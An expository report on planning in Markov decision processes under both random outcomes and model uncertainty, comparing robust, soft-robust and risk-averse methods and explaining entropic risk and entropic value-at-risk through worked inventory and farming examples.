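# Guarding against random outcomes and model error together in Markov decision processes, with entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk

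## Decisions under random outcomes and uncertain models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice in which each action earns a reward and leads, partly by chance, to a new state. Most planning methods for MDPs look for the best average result. In medicine, finance or farming, a plan that does well on average can still occasionally end in ruin, so a branch of the field studies how to plan while avoiding risk. Risk comes both from outcomes, which vary even when their probabilities are known, and from the probabilities themselves, which are seldom known exactly. In *RASR* (short for Risk-Averse Soft-Robust), Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) proposed guarding against both at once with a single risk measure, either entropic risk or the related entropic value-at-risk. A soft-robust method weighs many plausible models by their probability, whereas a robust method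 prepares for the worst one.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each choice, and transition probabilities. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the planner takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a shop sells one kind of heater and has room for two. The state is the number in stock each morning, which is 0, 1 or 2, and the action is the number to order. Ordered heaters arrive before opening, cost 3 each and sell for 10. A customer who finds the shelf empty goes elsewhere. Research problems of this type are larger but have the same structure. The test case in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2023) has five items with room for 100 of each, a holding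 cost for every unsold unit and a penalty for every unit of unmet demand.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, classifies policies by the information they use:

- A stationary policy looks only at the current state. "Order two whenever the shelf is empty" is one.
- A Markov policy may also look at the date, so the shop could order less as the season ends.
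- A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far.

Any of these policies can be deterministic, choosing one action, or randomized, drawing the action from a probability distribution. Simpler policies are better in practice, because a history-dependent policy may require the planner to store the whole past and, as Grand-Clément remarks, a randomized treatment rule is awkward to explain to the people who must apply it.

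The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; at γ = 0.9, a profit of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today. The return is a random variable, since the same policy earns more in a lucky run than in an unlucky one. The standard objective is to maximize the expected return.

### Random demand and unknown demand

Aleatory risk comes from random outcomes, and epistemic risk comes from not knowing the true model. Suppose a shop makes no sales on half of all days. A shopkeeper who knows this still faces aleatory risk, because he cannot tell whether tomorrow will be one of those days. A shopkeeper with only one week of records also faces epistemic risk, because as far as he knows the share could be a third or two thirds. Petrik's tutorial *Safe RL* (2023) makes the same distinction using a farm, where the weather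 is a source of aleatory risk and the pests' response to a pesticide is a source of epistemic risk.

A coin toss looks like pure chance until someone measures the exact motion of the coin. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model. An MDP already supplies that model, so any variation that remains once the transition probabilities are given is aleatory.

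*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes another common definition, that epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data removes. It argues that some ignorance remains after any amount of data from the usual source but disappears with one observation from elsewhere. For example, as long as the heater shop never stocks three heaters, no amount of sales data will show how often a third would have sold.

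### From sales counts to a posterior

Suppose that the shop has opened with two heaters on the shelf on seven days. It sold none on four of those days, one on two days, and both on one day. Write q₀, q₁ and q₂ for the unknown probabilities of these three results. They are also transition probabilities, because selling none leaves a stock of 2, selling one leaves 1, and selling both leaves 0. The probability of the record, as a function of the unknowns, is proportional to

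q₀⁴ · q₁² · q₂¹.

A Bayesian planner combines this with a prior, a distribution that expresses belief before the data. The convenient choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

q₀^(φ₀−1) · q₁^(φ₁−1) · q₂^(φ₂−1)

for positive parameters φ₀, φ₁ and φ₂. Setting all three to 1 makes the prior flat, so that no set of probabilities starts out ahead of another. Multiplying prior and data adds the exponents, and the result is again a Dirichlet distribution, now with parameters 1 + 4, 1 + 2 and 1 + 1, that is 5, 3 and 2. This is the posterior, the distribution over possible models after the data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the general rule, which is to add each count to its prior parameter. One can read the parameters as counts, with the prior standing for a few imaginary days of trading.

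A full MDP needs such a posterior for every state-action pair. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) makes these posteriors independent. For a shop, this wastes some data, because one heater in stock plus one on order gives the same full shelf as two in stock, and both situations could share their observations. Inventory models therefore often put the uncertainty on the demand distribution. In the five-item problem, demand follows a Poisson distribution, and the manager knows only that the average demand for each item is a whole number from 5 to 35.

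The mean model is the set of transition probabilities that results from averaging all possible models under the posterior:

p̄(s′ | s, a) = E[P(s′ | s, a)],

where the capital P marks the transition probabilities as random, because they are unknown. For a Dirichlet posterior each average is the parameter divided by the total of the parameters. The shop's mean model for a full shelf is thus 5/10, 3/10 and 2/10: a 50% chance of selling none, 30% of selling one and 20% of selling both. *EUBRL* (2025) writes the same quantity as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior mean. For a day without sales the frequency is 4/7, with weight 7/10, and the prior mean is 1/3, with weight 3/10, which again makes 0.5.

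A planner who sees only the mean model cannot tell how much evidence supports it. A posterior with parameters 50, 30 and 20 has the same mean model as the shop's posterior but rests on about ten times the evidence. The standard deviation of q₀ is about 0.15 under the shop's posterior and about 0.05 under the larger one.

The posterior also doesn't specify whether the unknown transition probabilities change during a run. Under the resampled model, which Hau and colleagues adopt and call dynamic uncertainty, each step uses a new, independent draw of the transition probabilities from the posterior. The fixed model keeps one unknown set of transition probabilities for the whole run, which is often more realistic but much harder to plan for.

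### The Bellman equation

With known transition probabilities, there is an efficient way to maximize the expected return. Let v(s) be the value of state s, the best expected return from that state onwards. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

v(s) = max over a of E[r(s, a, S′) + γ v(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. The reward here may depend on the next state, because the shop's takings depend on how many heaters leave the shelf. Hau and colleagues let it depend on the state and action alone.

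Suppose the shop has two days left, after which unsold heaters are worthless, and plans with the mean model. The calculation works backwards from the last day. That morning, a stock of two is worth 0.3 · 10 + 0.2 · 20 = 7. A stock of one is worth 5, since one heater sells with probability 0.5 and ordering another would cost more than it brings in. An empty shop is worth 2, because ordering one heater brings in 5 at a cost of 3. Ordering two would net only 1, bringing in 7 at a cost of 6.

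Now step back to the first morning, with an empty shop and γ = 0.9. Ordering one heater earns an expected 2 today and leaves a stock of one or none with equal probability, for a total of

2 + 0.9 · (0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 2) = 5.15.

Ordering two earns only 1 today but leaves more on the shelf:

1 + 0.9 · (0.5 · 7 + 0.3 · 5 + 0.2 · 2) = 5.86.

The empty shop should order two heaters on the first day and one on the second. The best policy is Markov and deterministic, but it is not stationary because the best order depends on how many days remain in the season. Grand-Clément proves that when the horizon is infinite and γ is below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is as good as any history-dependent one. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any two guesses at the values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the equation's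 only solution from any starting point.

All this depends on an easily overlooked fact about expectations. Consider three rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂ under a given policy, with r₀ already settled by the first state and action, and let S₁ be the second state. Then

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂] = r₀ + γ E[r₁ + γr₂] = r₀ + γ E[ E[r₁ + γr₂ | S₁] ].

The inner expectation on the right is the value of S₁, so the whole expression is a Bellman equation. Petrik sets out the three properties of expectation that the derivation uses. The first two are that a known amount such as r₀ can move outside the expectation, and so can a constant factor such as γ. The third is the tower property, E[X] = E[E[X | Y]], so the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. This property lets the planner replace everything that might happen after tomorrow with one number per state. Without it, knowing that a stock of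 two heaters has a value of 7 would not be enough to decide today's order.

### Putting a number on risk

An expected value does not reflect how widely outcomes vary. Petrik shows three policies for the farm that have the same expected seasonal profit, $1,000, but very different profit distributions, and a farmer close to bankruptcy would prefer some of them to others. Using variance to measure risk takes the spread into account, but it penalizes unusually good years as well as bad ones. Planning only for the worst case is usually far too cautious.

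A risk measure assigns one number to a random return, as expectation does, but it can give more weight to bad outcomes. Higher values are better throughout this report. Suppose the shop makes a profit of 10 in a season with probability 0.80, breaks even with probability 0.15, and loses 40 with probability 0.05. Its expected return is 6.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the (1−β)-quantile of the return. At β = 0.9 the shop's VaR is 0, because the return is at least 0 with probability 0.95 and at least 10 with probability only 0.80. VaR doesn't measure how far returns fall below the quantile, so it would still be 0 if the loss were 400 instead of 40.

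Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average of the worst (1−β) share of outcomes. The worst tenth of the shop's seasons consists in equal parts of the loss of 40 and of seasons that break even, so CVaR at 0.9 is −20. With the loss of 400 it would be −200. At β = 0 CVaR is the expectation, and as β approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. A common shortcut is to average all outcomes at or below VaR, and Petrik warns that this fails for discrete distributions. Here it would give −10, because it counts all of the break-even seasons when only a third of them belong to the worst tenth. The correct general formula is

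CVaR^β[X] = sup over z of ( z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / (1−β) ),

and z = 0 attains the supremum in the example.

The table lists several properties that determine what one can do with a risk measure. The definitions follow Hau and colleagues, and "value" means the number that the risk measure assigns.

| Property | In plain words | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A return that is never worse than another has at least as high a value | yes | yes |
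| Translation invariance | A certain extra payment of c raises the value by exactly c | yes | yes |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every outcome doubles the value, and likewise for any other factor ≥ 0 | yes | yes |
| Convexity | Mixing two returns is worth at least the same mixture of their values | no | yes |
| Coherence | The first three hold, and the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values | no | yes |
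| Law invariance | Returns with the same distribution have the same value | yes | yes |

Positive homogeneity means that switching from dollars to cents does not change which policy looks best. Law invariance means that only the distribution of the total reward matters, not the order in which good and bad days occurred. Convexity means that diversifying should not increase risk. (For rewards the inequality is actually one of concavity, but the property is still called convexity.) A convex risk measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity. Every coherent measure is convex, but a convex measure may lack positive homogeneity.

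An example with two stocks from Petrik's tutorial shows how VaR violates convexity. In three equally likely scenarios, the first stock returns 1, 1 and 0, and the second returns 0, −2 and 2. At β = 0.6, their VaRs are 1 and 0. A portfolio with 80% in the first and 20% in the second returns 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Its VaR is 0.4, while the same weighted average of the two stocks' VaRs is 0.8.

CVaR passes every test in the table, but it lacks the tower property, so a planner who replaces expectation with CVaR at each step of the Bellman equation optimizes something other than the CVaR of the return. Suppose a run leads with equal probability to one of two states. The return from the first is 0 or 10, and the return from the second is 4 or 6, again with equal probabilities. The worst half of the four outcomes is 0 and 4, so CVaR at β = 0.5 is their average, 2. Computed state by state, the conditional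 CVaRs are 0 and 4, and the CVaR of those two numbers is 0.

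## Why earlier methods treated the two risks separately

Methods for avoiding risk in MDPs long addressed either unlucky outcomes or errors in the model, but not both. Those that addressed unlucky outcomes assumed the model was known, while those that addressed model errors judged a policy within each model by its average return.

### Two objectives

Let R^π be the return of policy π, and let ψ be a risk measure such as CVaR. A risk-averse planner works with one known set of transition probabilities and solves

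max over π of ψ[R^π].

Here R^π varies only because runs vary. A soft-robust planner has a posterior, so the model P is random too, and solves

max over π of ψ[ E[R^π | P] ].

The inner expectation averages over all the runs that are possible within one model and gives a single number for that model. The risk measure then acts on how these numbers differ between models. A robust planner has only a set U of plausible models, without probabilities, and prepares for the worst of them:

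max over π of min over P in U of E[R^π | P].

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the robust objective as a special case of the soft-robust one, in which ψ is the lowest value a random variable can take. Under both objectives, the planner is neutral to random outcomes, because only the average return in each model enters the calculation.

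The variance of the return divides along the same line:

Var[R^π] = E[ Var[R^π | P] ] + Var[ E[R^π | P] ].

The term E[Var[R^π | P]] is the average spread within a model, which is aleatory, and Var[E[R^π | P]] is the spread between the models' averages, which is epistemic. The methods below use risk measures other than variance, but the formula shows the two kinds of spread they can account for. A soft-robust planner accounts only for the spread between models, while a risk-averse planner accounts only for the spread within the one model he has adopted.

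### Earlier methods and the risk they cover

Suppose the heater shop starts its last day with two heaters in stock, and only two demand patterns are plausible. The normal pattern has the same probabilities as the shop's earlier mean model (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for selling none, one or two), so the stock is again worth 7 on average. In the slow pattern, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the stock is worth 4 on average. The posterior probability of the normal pattern is 3/4.

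Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the robust approach, which would value the shelf at 4. They could keep a Bellman equation by letting the worst case vary from one state-action pair to the next:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of E[r(s, a, S′) + γ v(S′)],

where S′ follows p and U(s, a) is the set of plausible transition probabilities for that pair. A set of models that allows these separate choices is called rectangular. Rectangularity can make the planner too cautious. In the shop, a full shelf meets the same demand however it was filled, yet the robust planner may assume slow demand if both heaters were already in stock and normal demand if one arrived this morning.

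Worst-case plans are also often too conservative because they give an improbable model as much weight as a probable one. Delage and Mannor (2010) replaced the worst case with a percentile. They look for the policy with the highest VaR over models, where a policy's VaR is the highest average return it achieves with probability at least β. At β = 0.5, the shelf's VaR is 7, because the normal pattern has probability 3/4. Lobo and colleagues (2020) used CVaR over models. The worst half of the posterior is split equally between the slow and normal patterns, so the shelf's CVaR is 5.5.

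Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020) and Russel and colleagues (2020) applied the entropic risk measure (ERM) to the models. Its formula is

ERM^α[X] = −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)],

and a larger α means more aversion to risk. At α = 0.5 the shelf is worth 5.75. Derman and colleagues (2018) called their method soft-robust as well, but Hau and colleagues classify it as neutral to both kinds of risk, since it averages over models and over outcomes. That makes the shelf worth 6.25.

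Among risk-averse methods, Borkar and Meyn (2002) applied ERM to the outcomes of a known model, for the long-run average reward. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, maximized the CVaR of the discounted return, also with a known model. If the shop uses the normal pattern as its model, the worst half of its days are exactly those without a sale, so CVaR at β = 0.5 is 0.

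| Work | Risk measure over models | Risk measure over outcomes | Value of the full shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar; Nilim and El Ghaoui | worst case | expectation | 4 |
| Delage and Mannor | VaR | expectation | 7 (β = 0.5) |
| Lobo and colleagues | CVaR | expectation | 5.5 (β = 0.5) |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis; Russel and colleagues | ERM | expectation | 5.75 (α = 0.5) |
| Derman and colleagues | expectation | expectation | 6.25 |
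| Chow and colleagues | none, the model is known | CVaR | 0 (β = 0.5, normal pattern) |

Every value in the table except the last is a mixture of 7 and 4. A day without sales has a probability of at least 0.5 in both patterns, but averaging hides this before the risk measure is applied. The 0 in the last row does reflect such days, but it would be the same without the slow pattern.

The works also differ on whether the unknown model can change during a run. Delage and Mannor, like Lobo and colleagues, assume that it stays fixed, whereas Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, like Derman and colleagues, assume that it is resampled.

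### A gamble that looks safe in every model

A farmer can either plant a crop that depends on rain (policy A) or sign a fixed-price contract (policy B). The plausible models may differ in other ways, but in all of them A pays 0 or 10 with equal probability and B pays 4.5 for certain.

The average return of A is 5 in each model, so the soft-robust planner applies his risk measure to the constant 5. VaR, CVaR, ERM and the worst case all leave a constant unchanged, so he compares 5 with 4.5 and plants the crop, whichever measure he uses and whatever the risk level. He would still plant it if it paid −1,000 or 1,010, because the average would still be 5.

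A planner who applies ERM to the outcomes at α = 0.5 gets

−2 · log(0.5 · e⁰ + 0.5 · e⁻⁵) = 1.37

for A and 4.5 for B, and so signs the contract. CVaR at β = 0.5 leads to the same choice, with 0 for A. More data would not help the soft-robust planner to see the danger. As the evidence grows, the posterior narrows to one model and his objective turns into the ordinary expected return.

Some planners can still reasonably be neutral to random outcomes. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such farms whose harvests are independent. Its average return per farm under A has a standard deviation of only 0.16 and falls below 4.5 less than once in a thousand seasons. Luck largely cancels out across the company's farms, which it cannot do for a farmer with a single harvest. An error in the model, however, affects all the farms in the same direction, so the company has good reason to worry only about model error.

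### A disaster missing from the likeliest model

Now suppose the farmer must choose between a cheap pesticide (policy C) and a costly treatment that works on all pests (policy D). Based on his records, he is 90% sure that the local pests are susceptible to the pesticide. If they are, C pays 9 or 11 with equal probability, depending on the weather. If they are resistant, he loses the crop and C pays −100. D pays 5 in either case.

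A risk-averse planner who adopts the most likely model assumes that the pests are susceptible. ERM at α = 0.5 then gives C a value of 9.76, and even an infinitely risk-averse planner would value it at 9, the worst outcome in this model. Both values exceed the 5 from D, so the planner uses the pesticide. He has accounted for the risk from the weather but not for the possibility that the pests are resistant, which is the only event that could ruin him.

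Over both models, the expected return of C is

0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−100) = −1,

so someone with no aversion to risk at all would choose D, provided that he took both models into account. The variance formula makes the size of the omission plain. The spread within models contributes 0.9 to the variance of C and the spread between them contributes 1,089. The risk-averse planner responds to the weather, which accounts for less than a thousandth of the total.

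The error here comes from picking the most likely model. The mean model includes a 10% chance of losing 100, so a risk-averse planner who used it would avoid C. Averaging the models loses nothing in this example because there is only one decision and one outcome. Over a longer run, whether the mean model is enough depends on whether the model is fixed or resampled.

A soft-robust planner gets this choice right if he is at all averse to risk, but gets the choice between A and B wrong. A risk-averse planner who trusts the most likely model does the opposite.

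### Reasons for the split

Earlier methods treated the two risks separately partly because the methods came from different fields. The theory of coherent and convex risk measures developed in mathematical finance, where the problem is typically to value a position whose probabilities are given. Robust MDPs came from optimization and operations research, where researchers worried that a plan can fail badly when its parameters are slightly off. Benyamine and colleagues note that researchers introduced several models of uncertain MDPs independently, each with its own analysis.

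The vocabulary still reflects this history. Much of the literature on risk measures deals with losses, so its CVaR averages the largest values rather than the smallest. Grand-Clément points out that "soft-robust" also has more than one meaning. Some authors use it for averaging over several models, and others for a worst case in which departures from a reference model carry a penalty.

The fields also started from different data. A risk-averse method needs one set of transition probabilities, which a planner may have from a trusted simulator or a very long record. If the probabilities really are known, there is no epistemic risk to guard against. A robust method needs a set of plausible models, and a soft-robust method needs a posterior. Both suit a planner whose record is too short to estimate the model reliably, as is often the case in medicine, where patient data are limited. Problems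 arise when someone applies a method outside its intended conditions, such as a risk-averse method with probabilities estimated from a week of sales.

A further reason is computational. Dynamic programming works backwards through the Bellman equation and depends on the tower property, which most risk measures lack. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argue that choosing to use Bellman's principle also determines how risk can enter the objective. To optimize the CVaR of the return, planners usually add to the state a variable that tracks what has happened so far. This variable is continuous, so a problem with a few states becomes one with infinitely many. In the method of Chow and colleagues, the policy also depends on history.

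ERM has the tower property, but discounting makes that property harder to use because ERM is not positively homogeneous, so the factor γ cannot simply move outside it. Hau and colleagues knew of no earlier exact solution for the ERM of a discounted return, although exact solutions existed for long-run average rewards and for undiscounted problems.

Robust methods took the expectation over outcomes, which kept the familiar Bellman equation within each model. Taking the worst case over models added no difficulty as long as the set of models was rectangular, because the minimum also has a tower property, so the lowest of the conditional minima is the overall minimum. Replacing the worst case with a percentile over a fixed model made the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Benyamine and colleagues have since proved that very few risk measures over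 models permit an ordinary Bellman equation.

Each risk was hard enough to handle alone, so researchers studying one naturally left out the other. But Hau and colleagues contend that neutrality to random outcomes can itself make the computation harder than necessary. A method that takes an expectation over outcomes and applies a different risk measure to model error has to carry both operations through the run, and they do not generally combine into one.

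### Whether risk aversion and robustness are equivalent

Someone who knows either literature might reply that the distinction hardly matters, because risk aversion and robustness are mathematically the same. For a single random variable with finitely many outcomes, there is a theorem to this effect. Every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation:

ψ[X] = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X],

where 𝒬 is a set of alternative probability distributions for the outcomes. One can picture an adversary who picks the distribution in 𝒬 that is worst for the planner. For CVaR at level β, the adversary may raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/(1−β). At β = 0.9 the largest factor is 10. In the shop's risky season from before, the adversary therefore raises the probability of losing 40 from 0.05 to 0.5 and puts the other half on breaking even, which gives the CVaR of −20.

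*Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes* (Osogami, 2012) extended the connection to MDPs by showing that applying certain coherent risk measures step by step amounts to solving a robust MDP. Grand-Clément describes the corresponding sets of models. For CVaR, the set for each state-action pair contains all transition probabilities that are at most 1/(1−β) times the original ones. These sets are rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies.

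However, a planner usually cares about the risk of the total return, which for most risk measures differs from risk applied step by step. The two-step run at the end of the previous section leads either to a state with a return of 0 or 10 or to one with a return of 4 or 6. Its CVaR was 2 for the total return but 0 when applied step by step. The adversary's moves explain the gap. At β = 0.5, he can at most double the probability of an outcome. For the total return, he doubles the chances of 0 and 4 from a quarter to a half each, which gives an average of 2. He does this by leaving the first step unchanged and making the worse result certain in the second. Sending the run to the first state for certain would use up his allowance and leave 0 and 10 at even odds, for an average of 5.

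When CVaR is applied step by step, the adversary's limit on changing the probabilities resets at each step. It can first make the state with outcomes 0 and 10 certain, then make the outcome 0 certain. This raises the probability of that outcome fourfold, from one quarter to 1.

The CVaR of the total return thus corresponds to an adversary with one budget for the whole run, which is how Chow and colleagues interpret it. The adversary's options at each step depend on its earlier choices, so the set of models is not rectangular. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) has a similar budget, but measures its use by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The total expected divergence over the run may not exceed −log(1−β). VaR does not correspond to any such adversary, because every worst-case expectation is coherent and VaR is not.

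Hau and colleagues state that the equivalence is known only for risk measures with the tower property, and conclude that neither the risk-averse objective nor their joint one readily reduces to a robust MDP. More precisely, Grand-Clément shows that, for a given policy, the CVaR and the EVaR of the return do equal worst-case expectations over sets of models. But standard methods cannot solve the resulting robust problem, because the transition probabilities in these sets may depend on the whole history, the constraints link different states and time steps, and the sets can change with the policy.

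ERM, which is convex but not coherent, avoids the budget. Its adversary may choose any distribution over the outcomes that are possible under the original one, with a penalty of 1/α times the KL divergence. For the rain-dependent crop at α = 0.5, the adversary cuts the chance of earning 10 from 50% to 0.7%. The expected return drops to 0.067 and the penalty is 1.306, which sum to the 1.37 found earlier. Over a run, the penalties for the separate steps add up, so changing the distribution at one step does not limit the changes allowed at later steps. Osogami proved the matching result for MDPs, that minimizing an expected exponential utility of cost is equivalent to a robust MDP with a KL penalty.

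Even this equivalence does not protect the farmer with the pesticide. The adversaries for CVaR, EVaR and ERM can only reweight outcomes that have nonzero probability in the planner's model. If the pests are susceptible in the farmer's model, C's only possible payoffs are 9 and 11, and no reweighting produces a loss of 100. A robust planner would include the resistant pests because his set of models comes from the evidence. But if all those models give the rain-dependent crop even odds, his adversary cannot change them, and he will plant it.

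## Entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk

Unlike CVaR, ERM has the tower property, but its risk level depends on the units of the reward. EVaR combines ERM values at many risk levels, which removes the dependence on units, but it lacks the tower property.

This section uses one example throughout. A farmer's crop earns 10 with probability 0.95 and fails, earning 0, with probability 0.05. The return X has a mean of 9.5 and a variance of 4.75.

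### ERM as a certainty equivalent

A standard way to model aversion to risk is to choose an increasing utility function u and rank returns by E[u(X)]. Expected utility has no natural unit, so economists often convert it into a certainty equivalent, the certain amount z that has the same utility as the gamble:

u(z) = E[u(X)], so z = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]).

ERM is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility,

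u(x) = (1 − exp(−αx)) / α.

The inverse of this function is u⁻¹(y) = −(1/α) log(1 − αy), and 1 − αE[u(X)] equals E[exp(−αX)]. Substituting gives the formula from the previous section:

ERM^α[X] = −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)].

At α = 0.5, a good harvest has a utility of 1.987 and a failed one has 0, so the crop's expected utility is 1.887. The crop's ERM is 5.75, the certain payment with the same utility. The utility curve is so flat beyond 5.75 that the farmer would not accept a 5% risk of failure for another 4.25. At α = 0.1, the curve bends less and the ERM is 9.18.

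ERM approaches the expectation as α approaches 0, and the worst outcome with positive probability as α grows without limit. For the crop, ERM at large α is close to −log(0.05)/α, or about 3/α, which is 0.3 at α = 10.

For small α there is a useful approximation:

ERM^α[X] ≈ E[X] − (α/2) · Var[X].

The mean-variance approximation to ERM is exact when X has a normal distribution. For the crop, it gives 9.26 at α = 0.1, close to the true 9.18, but 8.31 at α = 0.5, where the true value is 5.75. Above α = 4 it is negative, although the crop never earns less than 0. Unlike ERM, the variance does not distinguish a rare failure from a rare windfall. Hau and colleagues also give a bound that holds for every α. If all returns lie in an interval of width w, ERM is at most αw²/8 below the mean. At α = 0.1, the crop's ERM is therefore at least 8.25.

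### The tower property and the measures that have it

Multiplying the definition of ERM by −α and taking exponentials gives, for the conditional version,

exp(−α · ERM^α[X | Y]) = E[exp(−αX) | Y].

The tower property follows in two steps:

ERM^α[ ERM^α[X | Y] ] = −(1/α) log E[ E[exp(−αX) | Y] ]
= −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)] = ERM^α[X].

The outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm, and the tower property of ordinary expectation does the rest.

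Suppose a forecast arrives in the middle of the season. With probability 0.25 it is bad, and the crop then fails with probability 0.2. Otherwise the crop is safe, so the overall chance of failure is still 0.05. At α = 0.5, the crop's ERM is 3.17 after a bad forecast and 10 after a good one, and the ERM of these two numbers is 5.75, as before. But at β = 0.9, computing in two steps lowers the crop's CVaR from 5 to 0 and its VaR from 10 to 0.

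The proof requires the same α in the inner and outer ERM. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies entropic risk with a level that may change over time and finds that it is time consistent, meaning it has the tower property, when the level stays constant. With α = 0.1 after the forecast and α = 0.5 before it, the crop would be worth 8.78, which is not its ERM at either level.

The same cancellation gives the tower property to any certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) with a strictly increasing, continuous u, not just the exponential. In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) proved the converse, that under mild continuity and monotonicity conditions every law-invariant measure with the tower property is such a certainty equivalent.

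Translation invariance then rules out every u except linear and exponential utility. Under square-root utility, for example, the crop is worth 9.03. Adding a guaranteed payment of 10 raises its value to 19.42, an increase of 10.39 rather than 10. A Bellman equation built on this measure would have to include the farmer's past earnings, because they affect how he values the next gamble.

The resulting theorem covers measures that are monotone, translation invariant, law invariant, time consistent and relevant, and that give 0 the value 0. A measure is relevant if any loss with positive probability lowers its value. Every measure that meets these conditions is ERM at some level α, with the expectation (α = 0) and the worst case (α = ∞) as limiting cases. Negative levels describe a taste for risk, so convexity requires α ≥ 0. ERM is coherent only at α = 0 and α = ∞. The theorem assumes a rich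 supply of randomness in every period, so another measure may happen to have the tower property in a particular small MDP.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, showed that two periods are enough for the result. They attributed its strength to law invariance, under which the value cannot depend on when uncertainty resolves. Step-by-step CVaR values the crop at 5 if the farmer learns nothing before the harvest and at 0 if the forecast comes first, although X has the same distribution in both cases. Beiglböck and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, adapted law invariance, which lets the value also depend on how information arrives. Many more measures satisfy it, including step-by-step CVaR.

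So ERM is unique only for a planner who cares about nothing but the distribution of the total return. That reasonably describes a farmer who can do nothing about the forecast. But if he has bills to pay mid-season, bad news may be worse early than late.

### What α means depends on the units

For a constant c > 0, the definition gives

ERM^α[cX] = −(1/α) log E[exp(−αcX)]
= c · ( −(1/(αc)) log E[exp(−αcX)] )
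= c · ERM^(αc)[X].

Multiplying the return by c therefore has the same effect as multiplying the risk level α by c and then multiplying the result by c. Hau and colleagues call this positive quasi-homogeneity, whereas ordinary positive homogeneity would leave α unchanged. This property later makes discounting manageable.

Suppose the crop's return is in thousands of dollars. At α = 0.1, the crop is worth about $9,180. If the farmer switches to dollars but leaves α at 0.1, the rule gives 1,000 · ERM^100[X], and the crop is worth about $30. He would have to change α to 0.0001 to keep his old preferences. The risk level has a unit, "per thousand dollars" or "per dollar", and we can't tell how cautious a planner is from a number such as 0.1 without knowing that unit.

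Larger stakes have the same effect as smaller units. At α = 0.1 the farmer prefers the crop to a guaranteed payment of 9. If both double, he compares 2 · ERM^0.2[X] = 17.23 with 18 and takes the payment. This is defensible, since people become more careful as the stakes grow.

This valuation is harder to defend for many independent gambles. The ERM of a sum of independent returns is the sum of their ERMs, so at α = 0.5 a company with 100 such fields would value them at 575 together. Their total return has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of about 22, so it has practically no chance of falling to 575. Lowering α to 0.005 raises the value to 949. The company would have to lower α as it grew, but the formula doesn't determine by how much.

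Petrik considers ERM often impractical for these reasons. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, raise the same problem with units and currencies but add that researchers typically normalize MDP rewards, which reduces it. Normalizing fixes the unit, but α = 0.1 still does not mean the same thing in two problems whose original stakes were very different.

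### From the Chernoff bound to EVaR

Most people find it easier to choose a probability than a value of α. A farmer might want a threshold t such that his return is t or less with probability at most 1 − β. For any α > 0, exp(α(t − X)) is at least 1 whenever X ≤ t, and it is positive otherwise. Taking expectations gives the Chernoff bound:

P(X ≤ t) ≤ exp(αt) · E[exp(−αX)].

The right-hand side equals 1 − β when

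t = ERM^α[X] + log(1−β)/α.

Every α thus produces a threshold that meets the farmer's condition. EVaR is the highest of them:

EVaR^β[X] = sup over α > 0 of ( ERM^α[X] + log(1−β)/α ).

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced EVaR and shows that a broad class of optimization problems can be solved efficiently with EVaR but are intractable with CVaR. EVaR equals the expectation at β = 0 and approaches the worst case as β approaches 1.

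For the crop at β = 0.9, the second term is −2.303/α:

| α | ERM^α[X] | log(0.1)/α | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.61 | −11.51 | −2.90 |
| 0.3 | 7.77 | −7.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | −4.61 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 2.99 | −2.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.50 | −1.15 | 0.35 |

A small α keeps ERM high but makes the second term very negative, while a large α lowers ERM but brings the second term close to zero. Their sum is largest near α = 0.5, which gives an EVaR of about 1.15.

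Since EVaR already searches over every α, a change of units does no harm:

EVaR^β[cX] = sup over α of ( c · ERM^(αc)[X] + log(1−β)/α ) = c · EVaR^β[X].

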